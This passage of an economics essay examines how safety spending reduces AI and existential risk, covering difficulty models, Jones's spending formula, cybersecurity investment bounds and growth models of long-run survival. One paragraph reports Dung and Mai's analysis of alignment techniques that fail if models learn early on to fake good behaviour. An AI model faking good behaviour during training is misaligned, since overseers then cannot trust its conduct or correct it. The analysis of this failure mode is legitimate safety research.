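Researchers can sometimes see that a solution isn't close; for example, nobody expects an extra $100 to solve fusion today. Cotton-Barratt thinks this matters less than it seems, because money spent now can still make the solution come sooner, though that helps less when there is a deadline.

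### The danger of a single best guess

Fin Moorhouse's *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) uses the log-uniform model to criticize a common argument. The argument is that the world isn't on track to solve some problem, but a focused extra push would probably be enough, so nearly all the value of a solution depends on that push.

Suppose the rest of the world will put in 100 units before the deadline, a group can add 20, and its best guess for D is 110. If the guess is exactly right, the group turns certain failure into certain success. But if D is log-uniform between 11 and 1,100, which is centered on the same guess, the group raises the chance of success by

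ln(120/100) ÷ ln(1,100/11) = 4 points

Using the best guess overstated the group's contribution 25-fold. Widening the range to between 1.1 and 11,000 halves the gain again, to 2 points. Moorhouse concedes that hardly anyone makes the mistake so explicitly, but thinks people working on AI do overestimate the chance that they or their community will decide the outcome. He recommends "moderate fatalism", which means accepting that one probably won't make the difference and doing the work because a small chance is enough to justify it.

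Cotton-Barratt replied that a point estimate can also understate the value of work. If the group's best guess were 500, its 20 units would seem worthless, because a total of 120 would fall far short of 500. But if D is log-uniform between 50 and 5,000, the 20 units are worth the same 4 points as before. Moorhouse agreed that he should have said so.

In this model, the value of extra work hardly depends on the best guess of how much work alignment needs, provided that current effort lies inside the plausible range. Two people who are equally unsure should value extra work about equally, even if one thinks alignment is nearly within reach and the other thinks it is far off. The value drops to nothing only for someone confident enough to rule out success at anything near the current level of effort.

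Moorhouse also warns against multiplying averages. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a box holds a nearly impossible puzzle with a $1,000 prize or an easy one with a $1 prize. An attempt is worth just under $1, because the large prize comes with the puzzle that almost nobody can solve. Multiplying the average prize (about $500) by the average chance of solving the puzzle (about a half) gives about $250. Estimates for AI can go wrong in the same way if the risk is highest in the worlds where alignment is hardest.

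### How much can tractability vary?

If returns are logarithmic, problems may differ less in tractability than people suppose. Thomas Kwa argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) that most problems worth considering should lie within a hundredfold range. His baseline is a 10 percent chance of solving a problem per doubling of resources, which is also what the box from 1 to 1,000 gives. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10 percent chance, and Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than this. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved by a single doubling, and people rarely find one that is also important and neglected.

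One of Kwa's examples was the Riemann hypothesis. He expected that with 1,000 times the resources, humanity would have much better than a 10 percent chance of settling it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude proved it in November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs, and independent mathematicians confirmed that every step was valid. The result fits Kwa's guess, though it is hard to say how many doublings of effort the AI supplied.

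The range is narrow largely because of the logarithm. In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt writes tractability as p ÷ ln(y/z), where z is the effort so far and p is the chance of success by the time total effort reaches y. If y rises from 100 times the effort so far to a million times, tractability falls only from 0.22p to 0.07p. For a given p, a 10,000-fold disagreement about how much effort alignment might need would therefore change the value of work only about threefold.

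But p can be close to zero, and so can the chance that a solution lies near the current level of effort. Kwa's exceptions cover both possibilities. Some problems may be unsolvable in theory, and for others, such as teleportation, there is no plan of attack. He also excludes problems whose returns are far from logarithmic, like a heap of trash that costs about the same per truckload to remove until it is gone.

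It is debatable whether alignment has a plan of attack. Commenters on Kwa's post discussed a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a math problem without success. One thought the student probably still had more than a 1 percent chance of solving it in the next 100 hours, since they might find a trick. Another thought the chance could be lower if the student had tried every known tool and couldn't learn new ones. The first commenter agreed that it could be below 1 percent for some problems, but thought a whole field of researchers was less likely to get stuck because they can look for new tools.

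The heuristic is also easy to misuse. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* describes an imaginary program to vaccinate 100 people that redefines its problem to include 100,000 more people in a war zone, whom it has almost no way to reach. The problem is now about 1,000 times as important. If tractability can fall by no more than a factor of 100, the program looks ten times better, although it would still spend the money on the same 100 people. It is easy to make the same error with "making AI go well", which includes many things that no current research could affect.

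### A bad approach or a hard problem?

All these models treat units of effort as interchangeable, so ten failed units count as the same evidence however researchers spent them. Wu (2026) drops that assumption in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*. In this economic model, a researcher can pay to come up with a new approach at any time. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and the researcher can't tell which. Work on a flawed approach never succeeds, while work on a valid one produces a breakthrough at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easier.

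A failure could then mean that the approach is invalid or that the problem is hard. In one of Wu's simulations, an approach has a 75 percent chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach yields breakthroughs at an average rate of 2 per unit of effort on an easy problem and 0.25 on a hard one. After one failed unit on the first approach, the chance that the approach is valid drops from 75 to 58 percent, and the chance that the problem is hard rises from 50 to 70 percent. If a unit spent on a second approach also fails, the chance that the problem is hard rises to 85 percent, and the chance that the first approach is valid climbs back to 64 percent, because a hard problem has become a more likely explanation for its failure.

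For this reason, the best strategy in Wu's model alternates between trying new approaches and returning to old ones. If the researcher knew the difficulty, they would never go back to an abandoned approach.

If the researcher instead persists with the first approach, the chance that the problem is hard is about 55 percent after ten failed units of work, lower than after one. The approach is then almost certainly flawed if the problem is easy and probably flawed if it is hard, and failure on a flawed approach is no evidence about difficulty. As failures continue, the chance falls back toward the original 50 percent. If the researcher had spent one unit on each of ten approaches and all had failed, the chance of a hard problem would be above 99.9 percent.

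The same total effort can thus be almost no evidence that a problem is hard or nearly conclusive evidence. To update on past alignment spending, a funder would need to know how many distinct approaches it paid for as well as its size. There is some reason to expect that it paid for too few. In a version of Wu's model with an investor, the investor can't observe what the entrepreneur works on, and the entrepreneur bears the cost of new ideas but keeps only part of the reward. As a result, the entrepreneur stays too long with each approach. Researchers on grants may face similar incentives, in which case a long record of failure would be weaker evidence of difficulty than the amount spent suggests.

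## What if each unit of spending removes a fixed share of the remaining risk?

A lot of practical safety work reduces the danger without eliminating it, whereas in a model of unknown difficulty, effort either solves the problem or leaves the danger unchanged. For example, a company might test an AI model before release, monitor it in use and limit who can reach its riskiest abilities. Each of these protections catches some failures and misses others. If every new protection works equally well on whatever the others missed, the result is exponential reduction, in which each further unit of effort removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk.

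### From safeguards to a curve

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent without safeguards, and each safeguard independently stops a fifth of the dangerous failures that reach it. The first lowers the risk to 16 percent, the second to 12.8, the third to 10.2 and the tenth to 2.1. The gains shrink because each safeguard has fewer failures left to stop. For n safeguards that each stop a fraction q,

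risk = R₀ × (1 − q)^n

where R₀ is the risk without any. If every safeguard costs one unit of effort, n equals the total effort E, and the same curve is

risk = R₀ × e^(−kE), with k = −ln(1 − q)

In the example k is 0.223, and it takes 3.1 safeguards to halve the risk. Halving it again takes another 3.1.

Safeguards may not reach all of the danger. If 4 of the 20 points come from developers who refuse to use any, those 4 points are a floor risk and only the other 16 shrink. With F for the floor,

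risk = F + (R₀ − F) × e^(−kE)

and ten safeguards leave 5.7 percent instead of 2.1.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg apply the same multiplication to extinction risks in general in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. To cause extinction, a threat has to start a catastrophe, which then has to become global and kill everyone. The probability of extinction is the product of the chances of getting past each stage, so halving any one of them halves the total. But some are harder to halve than others. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for example, hardly anything could stop the damage from becoming global. They also expect diminishing returns at each stage as people use up the easy improvements.

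Exponential reduction requires a steady supply of new safeguards that each remove the same share of the remaining risk at the same cost. If each halving of the risk instead required doubling total spending, risk would be inversely proportional to spending and would fall much more slowly.

### Jones's formula

The economist Charles Jones used an exponential curve with a floor to ask how much of its income a society should spend on reducing existential risk from AI. His starting point was COVID-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent, and many experts put the risk from AI at least that high. His formula is

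δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here x is the amount each person spends on safety and N is the number of people, so Nx is total spending. The probability of extinction is δ(x), and δ₀ is its value if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most a share φ of that risk, so the floor risk is (1 − φ)δ₀. The effectiveness of spending is α, and e^(−αNx) is the fraction of the removable risk that remains. The danger comes only once, at the end of a period of T years.

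A person who wants the best budget should keep moving money from consumption to safety until the last dollar does equal good in either use:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

On the left is the benefit of a little more consumption, c. On the right is the marginal value of safety spending, −δ′(x), times the worth of the person's future life, V, which β discounts because it lies in the future. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives

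spending ÷ consumption = elasticity of risk × risk × value of life

with the value of life in multiples of consumption. US regulators value a life at about $10 million, and consumption per person was $56,000 in 2023, so the last factor is about 180. Jones took the risk as 1 percent and supposed that the elasticity is at least 0.01, meaning that 1 percent more spending cuts the risk by at least a ten-thousandth of its value. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent.

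This answer depends as much on the elasticity as on the risk. A risk of 0.1 percent with an elasticity of 0.1 would also give 1.8 percent. In his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put question marks beside the elasticity of 0.01. In his dollar version of the calculation, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to someone whose life is worth $10 million, and multiplying that by the elasticity gives $1,000 per person.

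### Calibration and results

Jones assumed a starting risk of 1 percent over ten years, half of which spending could remove. The parameter ξ is the fraction of that removable risk that spending one year's entire GDP would eliminate, and he set it to one half as well. Spending a year's GDP would thus lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625 percent. In the baseline, Jones gave no value to future generations.

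These are the best budgets he reported, as a share of GDP in every year of the period:

| Assumption | Best budget | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
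| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective safety work doesn't always justify more spending. The justified budget is smaller at 80 percent effectiveness than at 50, because less spending is needed to remove most of the risk. It is also smaller at 20 percent than at 50, because spending removes so little risk.

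Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input uniformly from a range: a starting risk of 0 to 2 percent, a removable share of 0 to 100 percent, an effectiveness of 0 to 99 percent, a value of life of $5 million to $15 million, and a period of 5 to 20 years. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the simulations and zero in 33.1 percent. Jones told Gilson (2026), who covered the work for Stanford's business school, that the right amount is far more than anyone spends now.

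The zeros come from low starting risks, small removable shares and ineffective spending. Jones derived an approximate test, in which the best budget is zero if

ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1

Willingness to pay is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of consumption. It is 0.6 in the baseline, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. The left side falls below 1 if either the removable share or the effectiveness is divided by five, or if the starting risk is 0.1 percent. With the other parameters at their baseline values, Jones's full equation gives zero if the starting risk is below about 0.24 percent, the removable share is below about 12 percent, or the effectiveness is below about 15 percent. In the simulations, several moderately low values can together produce the same result.

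### A mismatch of units

The 15.8 percent is too high because the spending would cost more than the risk reduction is worth. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. That would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. Even eliminating all the removable risk would be worth only $50,000 per person.

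The cause is a mismatch of units. Jones counts spending as a share of ten years' income, so one year's GDP is x = 0.1, but he counts the value of life in single years of consumption. The length of the period therefore multiplies the benefit of spending but not its cost. When the units match, the first dollar in the baseline buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best budget is zero.

With the correction, the right budget is 15.8 percent of GDP for a starting risk of 10 percent and 8.3 percent for a starting risk of 5 percent. Someone who accepts AI researchers' median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, and the rest of the calibration, should still want to spend a large share of GDP. At a starting risk of 1 percent, spending would need another justification, such as concern for future generations. Counting one future generation raises the corrected budget to a few percent. The simulations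 need the same correction. By a rough integration over Jones's ranges, the best budget is then zero in more than four-fifths of them.

The value of life is also open to question. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, estimated that US spending on asteroid defense implies a value of roughly $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the figure Jones's calculation uses for someone ten years from now. At that value, even the uncorrected baseline budget would be zero. Governments may be spending too little on asteroids, and Chevalier suggests that the public finds very small probabilities hard to judge. Spending may also be low because a country pays the full cost of preventing extinction but shares the benefit with everyone else, which would hold back AI safety spending too.

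### An effectiveness nobody has measured

The value of ξ is not estimated from data. The range of 0 to 99 percent covers nearly every possibility, from safety spending that does nothing to a year's GDP of spending that removes almost all the removable risk. Other models also lack data. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) describes the numerical results as a scenario built from risk judgments.

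Not knowing ξ also changes the shape of the curve. If ξ is 0.5, three years' worth of GDP leaves 12.5 percent of the removable risk. If ξ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the expected fraction left after n years' worth of GDP is

1 ÷ (n + 1)

so three years' worth leaves 25 percent, and nine years' worth leaves 10 percent instead of 0.2. In the worlds where spending works well, the removable risk is soon gone, and most of what remains is in worlds where spending hardly works. Someone who is sure that reduction is exponential but has no idea of its rate should therefore forecast a curve that isn't exponential. It is the curve E ÷ (E + k), on which the odds of success are proportional to effort.

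The average budget of 8.1 percent has a related weakness, because Jones found the best budget for each simulated world as if the spender knew which world was real, then averaged the results. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing. Lashkari raises the possibility of judging each budget by the worst plausible risk curve instead. This wouldn't necessarily lead to more spending, since spending may not reduce the risk at all under that curve.

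Lashkari also questions whether safety spending is a separate quantity, because most proposals for reducing the danger also affect how AI develops. For example, a rule that slows AI down has costs and benefits that don't appear in x.

### The first dollar

Risk falls exponentially with spending in this model, so the first dollar removes the most risk. In Jones's baseline, the first tenth of a year's GDP removes 0.033 percentage points of risk, and the last tenth removes 0.018. If the first dollar isn't worth spending, no later dollar is either, which is why optimal spending is exactly zero in so many simulations.

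If AI safety has a threshold, so that spending achieves little until it reaches a certain level, each unit doesn't remove a fixed share of the remaining risk. A large program could then be worthwhile even where Jones finds that optimal spending is zero, and a small program might not be worth funding even where he finds that it is positive.

In computer security, economists use the Gordon–Loeb model of 2002 to calculate how much a firm should spend to protect its data. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) explains that the model assumes spending reduces the chance of a breach with diminishing returns, and that for the two types of spending-risk curve originally studied, the best budget is never more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss.

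For an exponential curve this takes only a few steps. Suppose the expected loss is L before any spending. A firm that spends E faces a total cost of

L × e^(−kE) + E

which is lowest when e^(kE) = kL. The best budget is then ln(kL) ÷ k, and dividing by L gives

spending ÷ expected loss = ln(kL) ÷ (kL)

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 1/e when kL = e. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), this 1/e ceiling holds for any log-convex curve, meaning one where each unit of spending removes the same fraction of the remaining risk as the previous unit, or a smaller one. The exponential curve meets this condition with equality, because the fraction stays constant.

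In Jones's baseline, the expected loss from removable risk is $50,000 per person. However effective safety spending was, the most worth spending would be about 37 percent of that loss, or $18,400 per person, which is 2.2 percent of GDP a year for ten years. But *Investing in Cybersecurity* notes that the 37 percent rule can fail for other relationships between spending and risk. If spending $45,000 per person eliminated the whole $50,000 loss and any smaller sum achieved nothing, the best budget would be 90 percent of the loss.

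### When safeguards fail together

The derivation also needs each safeguard to stop the same fraction of failures whatever the earlier ones let through. A shared flaw breaks this condition and has the same effect as a floor. If there is a probability f that some flaw defeats every safeguard, the risk is

R₀ × [f + (1 − f)e^(−kE)]

which is Jones's formula with f in place of 1 − φ. His floor can therefore stand for a flaw common to all safeguards as well as for danger that no safeguard addresses. A floor of the first kind could fall if someone found the flaw.

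Safeguards can also overlap partially. Suppose there are 100 dangerous failures, of which 50 are easy to catch and 50 are hard, and each safeguard stops 90 percent of the easy ones that reach it and 10 percent of the hard ones. The first safeguard stops 50 of the 100. The second stops only 18 percent of what is left and the third 11 percent, because nearly all the remaining failures are hard. After three safeguards 36.5 failures remain, compared with 12.5 if each had stopped half of the failures that reached it, as the first did.

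*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as models learning early on to fake good behavior. Training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model are the three cheapest techniques to adopt, and all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. Techniques with different vulnerabilities tend to cost more or perform worse. One example is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. Six of the seven techniques could fail if models generalize from their safety training in dangerous ways.

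Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than measured failure rates. If it is roughly right, further protection costs more once developers have adopted the cheap techniques, and risk falls more slowly than exponentially as spending rises. They recommend that researchers often favor a technique that fails in unusual cases over a more reliable one that fails in the same cases as the others.

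### What a floor does to large budgets

A floor on risk has little effect when budgets are small but becomes the main factor when they are large. The table compares Jones's baseline with a curve that has no floor, on which each year's worth of GDP spent removes a quarter of all the remaining risk. Both curves give the same risk reduction for the first year's worth of GDP.

| Years' worth of GDP spent | Risk with a 0.5% floor | Risk with no floor |
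|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 2 | 0.63% | 0.56% |
| 3 | 0.56% | 0.42% |
| 5 | 0.52% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 0.50% | 0.06% |

With the floor, spending a second five years' worth of GDP removes less than 0.02 percentage points of risk, compared with 0.18 without it. Early results would look almost the same on both curves, so a funder could see steady progress for a long time before learning that spending could not remove half the risk.

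The elasticity of risk also depends on whether the curve has a floor. Without one, it keeps rising with spending, because 1 percent of a bigger budget is a bigger sum and each dollar still removes the same fraction of the risk. In Jones's baseline, which has a floor, it never exceeds 0.28 and falls back toward zero as the risk approaches the floor. It is also close to zero when spending has barely begun, because 1 percent of a tiny budget buys almost nothing. A low elasticity can therefore mean either that a field has barely started or that it has already removed nearly all the risk it can.

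When the budget is large, increasing the share of risk that spending can remove reduces risk more than making each unit of spending more effective. If a year's GDP removed 80 percent of the removable risk instead of 50 percent, the risk in Jones's model would approach 0.5 percent with less spending but never fall below it. If 80 percent of the risk were removable instead of half, the risk could fall close to 0.2 percent.

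## How do growth models link safety spending to long-run survival?

Jones's 2025 model treats AI as a one-time danger, after which the survivors are safe. But some technologies stay dangerous for as long as people have them. If the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, however small, catastrophe will eventually happen. Economists have used growth models to study whether a society facing such continuing danger will spend enough on safety as it gets richer, and soon enough, to survive indefinitely.

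### Why the hazard has to keep falling

If the hazard rate stays at 1 percent a year, the cumulative hazard H after a century is 1, and the chance of having survived is e^(−1), or 37 percent. After five centuries, that chance is 0.7 percent.

Now suppose the hazard rate starts at 1 percent and halves every 20 years. Added up over all future time, it comes to

H = 0.01 × 20 ÷ ln 2 = 0.29

so the chance of surviving for ever is e^(−0.29), or 75 percent. About 97 percent of the danger falls in the first century.

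A hazard that falls too slowly is no better in the end than a constant one. If the hazard rate t years from now is 1 ÷ (100 + t), it also starts at 1 percent and never stops falling. But the chance of surviving t years is then 100 ÷ (100 + t), which is 50 percent after a century, 9 percent after a millennium and zero in the limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if the hazard falls in proportion to 1 ÷ t^κ, long-run survival is possible only if κ is greater than 1. (They leave out natural dangers such as asteroids, which an estimate they cite puts below 1 in 870,000 a year.)

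### A model with two sectors

Leopold Aschenbrenner drafted the first version of the model alone in 2019 and released it in 2020. In Aschenbrenner's draft, people are either workers or scientists, and both kinds can work in a consumption sector or a safety sector. Consumption brings dangers with it, such as carbon emissions or more powerful AI. Safety goods range from pollution control to laboratory protection. The hazard rate is

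hazard rate = k × C^a ÷ S^b

where C is the world's total consumption, S is its total output of safety goods and k is a constant. The exponent b is the elasticity of risk, applied to the hazard rate: 1 percent more safety output lowers the hazard by b percent. In Aschenbrenner's illustration a is 0.4 and b is 0.3, so doubling consumption raises the hazard by 32 percent and doubling safety output lowers it by 19 percent.

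If the two sectors always keep the same shares of workers and scientists, both grow at the same rate, G, and the hazard grows at

(a − b) × G

Growth makes the world safer without anyone trying harder if b is larger than a, and more dangerous if a is larger. With the illustrative values and 2 percent growth, the hazard rises slowly, by 0.2 percent a year, but catastrophe is still certain eventually.

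Society can do better by moving people into safety, up to a limit. In this type of model new ideas get harder to find, so progress depends on having ever more researchers, and in the long run output per person grows at r × n, where n is population growth and r measures the returns to research. Suppose nearly everyone works on safety and consumption per person stays level. Total consumption then grows at n, safety output grows at n + rn, and the hazard grows at

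a × n − b × (n + rn)

which is negative only if

a < b × (1 + r)

Aschenbrenner cites a plausible range of 1/2 to 2 for r. With b at 0.3, society can therefore avoid catastrophe if a is below 0.45 at the low end of that range, or below 0.9 at the high end. If a is above the limit, no division of labor is enough to avoid catastrophe. Halting population growth wouldn't help for long, because progress in safety would stop too and the hazard would remain at the same level.

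### Why richer people buy more safety

When a lies between b and b × (1 + r), survival is possible only if people choose to shift enough effort into safety. Whether they do depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer, which economists measure with a number, γ. A 1 percent rise in consumption adds an amount of utility proportional to c^(1−γ), where c is consumption per person. If γ is 1, this gain is the same at any income, but if γ is 1.5, someone four times as rich gains half as much.

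When γ is above 1, as most estimates suggest, utility also has a ceiling. A rich person gains little from consuming more but would lose all future utility by dying. Jones (2016) found in *Life and Growth* that the value of life may therefore rise faster than consumption, so that a society should accept slower consumption growth than it could achieve. In that model, people buy protection against their own deaths. Aschenbrenner applied the idea to a catastrophe that kills everyone.

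| | Fixed shares | Best plan, γ of 1 or less | Best plan, γ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a < b | Survival possible | Survival possible | Survival possible |
| a between b and b × (1 + r) | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain | Survival possible |
| a > b × (1 + r) | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |

The "best plan" is the one an imagined planner would choose for everyone, even if that planner cares much less about the distant future than about the present.

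In the middle row with γ above 1, the hazard rises while people are poor and prefer consumption, then falls as they become rich enough to prefer safety. Aschenbrenner calls this the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, on which pollution rises and then falls as a country develops. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds the shift toward safety consistent with data, and suggests the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy as a possible example. That spending increase is weak evidence about existential risk, because cleaner energy also reduces harms people can already see.

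In Aschenbrenner's simulation, which starts from a hazard of 0.1 percent a year today, humanity has a 19.3 percent chance of long-run survival. If population grows at 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent for 30 years, making the world permanently richer, the chance rises to 20.8 percent. The hazard is higher at first, but people turn to safety earlier. A baby boom that leaves the world no richer afterwards only adds risk. The predicted benefit of faster growth is hard to test, because only the extra danger would be visible over the next few centuries.

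These timescales make the curve hard to apply to AI, which may become dangerous within a decade. At 2 percent growth, people would be 22 percent richer after ten years. With γ at 1.5, an extra 1 percent of consumption would be worth about 10 percent less to them, which would hardly change how much safety they want. If AI raised growth to 30 percent a year, they would be 20 times as rich after ten years, and an extra 1 percent of consumption would be worth 78 percent less.

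### The rebuilt model

By December 2024 Trammell and Aschenbrenner had replaced the two sectors with a single choice. Technology, A, sets the most that people could consume. A planner decides what fraction of this, x, they actually consume. The rest goes to safety, or people forgo it because the planner has banned some risky product. The hazard rate is

hazard rate = k × A^α × x^β

with α above zero, so that better technology is more dangerous if policy stays the same. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that β is larger than α. Since x is consumption divided by A, the formula can be rewritten as

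hazard rate = k × A^(α−β) × C^β

which shows that a society becomes safer if it keeps its consumption level and puts every gain from technology into safety. Finally, they set β above 1 to give safety spending diminishing returns. With β at 2, giving up the first tenth of consumption lowers the hazard by 19 percent of its original value, and giving up the second tenth lowers it by 17.

This risk curve has no floor: as x approaches zero, so does the hazard. The prospect of long-run survival depends on that.

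Once the planner starts paying for safety, the last bit of consumption has to be worth exactly the danger it brings. Consuming 1 percent more raises the hazard by β percent, so

C^(1−γ) = β × hazard rate × V

where V is the value of humanity's future. Rearranged, this is

hazard rate = C^(1−γ) ÷ (β × V)

Long-run survival is possible only if γ is above 1. In that case, V approaches a ceiling and the hazard falls as consumption, C, grows. If γ is below 1, V grows as fast as C^(1−γ), and the hazard settles at a constant level. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for long-run survival.

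In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, γ is 1.5, α is 1, β is 2 and technology grows by 2 percent a year. The hazard eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year, so it halves every 173 years. Consumption grows by 0.8 percent a year, but the fraction of potential output that people consume halves every 58 years, so nearly all output eventually goes to safety. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that humanity can avoid extinction in this model only if the consumed fraction falls toward zero fast enough.

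The example gives a 65 percent chance of long-run survival from today, compared with 19.3 percent in the 2019 simulation. Both put the current hazard at about 0.1 percent a year, but the hazard peaks in about 25 years in the example and climbs for centuries in the simulation. People could therefore agree on how dangerous the world is now and still disagree greatly about its chance of long-run survival.

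The planner in the example spends nothing on safety before the peak. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this potentially unappealing and say that making the first bit of safety spending far more effective would remove it without changing the long run. If people instead gave up 10 percent of their consumption from now until the peak, the hazard would be 19 percent lower for 25 years, reducing H by about 0.006 and raising the chance of survival by 0.4 percentage points. The planner rejects this trade because it discounts the future by 2 percent a year, but someone who cares mainly about long-run survival might accept it.

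### How faster growth can lower risk

Faster growth can lower cumulative risk in two ways. First, it shortens the time people spend at each dangerous level of technology. If the hazard depends only on that level, passing through a range of levels twice as fast halves the risk from them. Second, it makes people rich enough to want safety sooner, which is the Kuznets curve effect. Expecting growth also helps, because a more valuable future justifies more protection now. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, jumping ahead by ten years' worth of technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

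Stopping growth, by contrast, makes eventual catastrophe certain if the current hazard is above zero. Going back to safer technology wouldn't solve this either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard might be lower, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again, and if this cycle repeated enough times, it would presumably end in catastrophe.

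The case for faster technological growth assumes that protection speeds up along with the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is A × x and x falls over time as 1 ÷ (1 + t)², regardless of how fast technology advances. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard H is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 percent. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, H is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Accelerating AI while safety research continues at its old pace would be closer to this example than to balanced growth.

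It may also be possible to lower the peak without changing the speed of growth. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested spending a larger share of resources on safety while keeping growth constant, and thought most people worried about existential risk were already trying to do this.

### What transition risk changes

So far the danger has been state risk. If the act of developing new technology is itself dangerous, speed no longer has the same advantage. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent transition risk as

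hazard rate = (speed of progress)^ζ × f

where f depends on the technology and on policy. Doubling the speed halves the time a given stretch of progress takes, so the cumulative hazard from that stretch is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* had this case in mind when comparing technologies to balls drawn from an urn, an analogy of Bostrom's in which a black ball means catastrophe. Drawing faster brings the black ball sooner but doesn't make it more likely. If ζ is 1.5, because simultaneous experiments are more dangerous than successive ones, doubling the speed raises the transition risk by 41 percent.

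Policy can partly offset this. Expected growth still makes the planner more careful, so acceleration can lower transition risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1.

With both kinds of risk there can be a best speed. Suppose that at today's speed a stretch of progress carries a state hazard of 0.2 and a transition hazard of 0.1, and that ζ is 2. At v times today's speed, with policy unchanged,

H = 0.2 ÷ v + 0.1 × v

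which is lowest when v is 1.41. The world should then speed up by 41 percent. But if the transition hazard were 0.4 instead of 0.1, the best v would be 0.71, and the world should slow down by 29 percent.

The December 2025 version of the paper concludes that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. That rate could still be lower than today's, so the result doesn't justify the conclusion in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog commentary, that we shouldn't slow down. The result rules out permanent stagnation wherever there is state risk, but deciding whether AI in particular should move faster or slower would require estimates of both hazards and ζ.

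### How much risk is growth worth?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner study how growth affects the chance of survival, while two related models deal with how much risk people should accept for the sake of growth. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers an AI that raises both incomes and the danger of extinction. According to *Markus Academy Chad Jones 26 May 2023* (Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance, 2023), a planner in this model chooses the number of years of AI use that maximizes the probability of survival times the utility of consumption.

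Suppose AI adds 10 percent a year to consumption and a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, and that a year of life is initially worth six years' consumption. If γ is 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a 4.4 percent chance of extinction. However, people might accept more risk if AI could lengthen their lives, according to *AI acceleration*, a piece in the newsletter Faster, please! Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticize this model's assumption that stopping is perfectly safe.

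Growiec and Prettner compare a world in which human decision-making limits growth to 1.75 percent a year with one in which AI takes over and growth rises to 30 percent. In their preferred case, γ is 1.5 and the planner discounts the future at 3 percent a year. This planner would build the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28 percent. With γ at 1, the threshold would be 45 percent. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would build the AI only if extinction were at least 196 years away. If the hazard rose with the logarithm of consumption and nobody spent anything to reduce it, the planner would never build the AI.

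Growiec and Prettner's threshold of 0.28 percent depends on a very high value of life. Their thresholds imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life is just better than death. One would get that ratio by counting consumption in dollars a year and setting the break-even level at one dollar. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same utility function but put the value at about 4 years' consumption, close to an estimate of 5 for the United States. With Trammell and Aschenbrenner's value, the threshold rises from 0.28 percent to about 21 percent.

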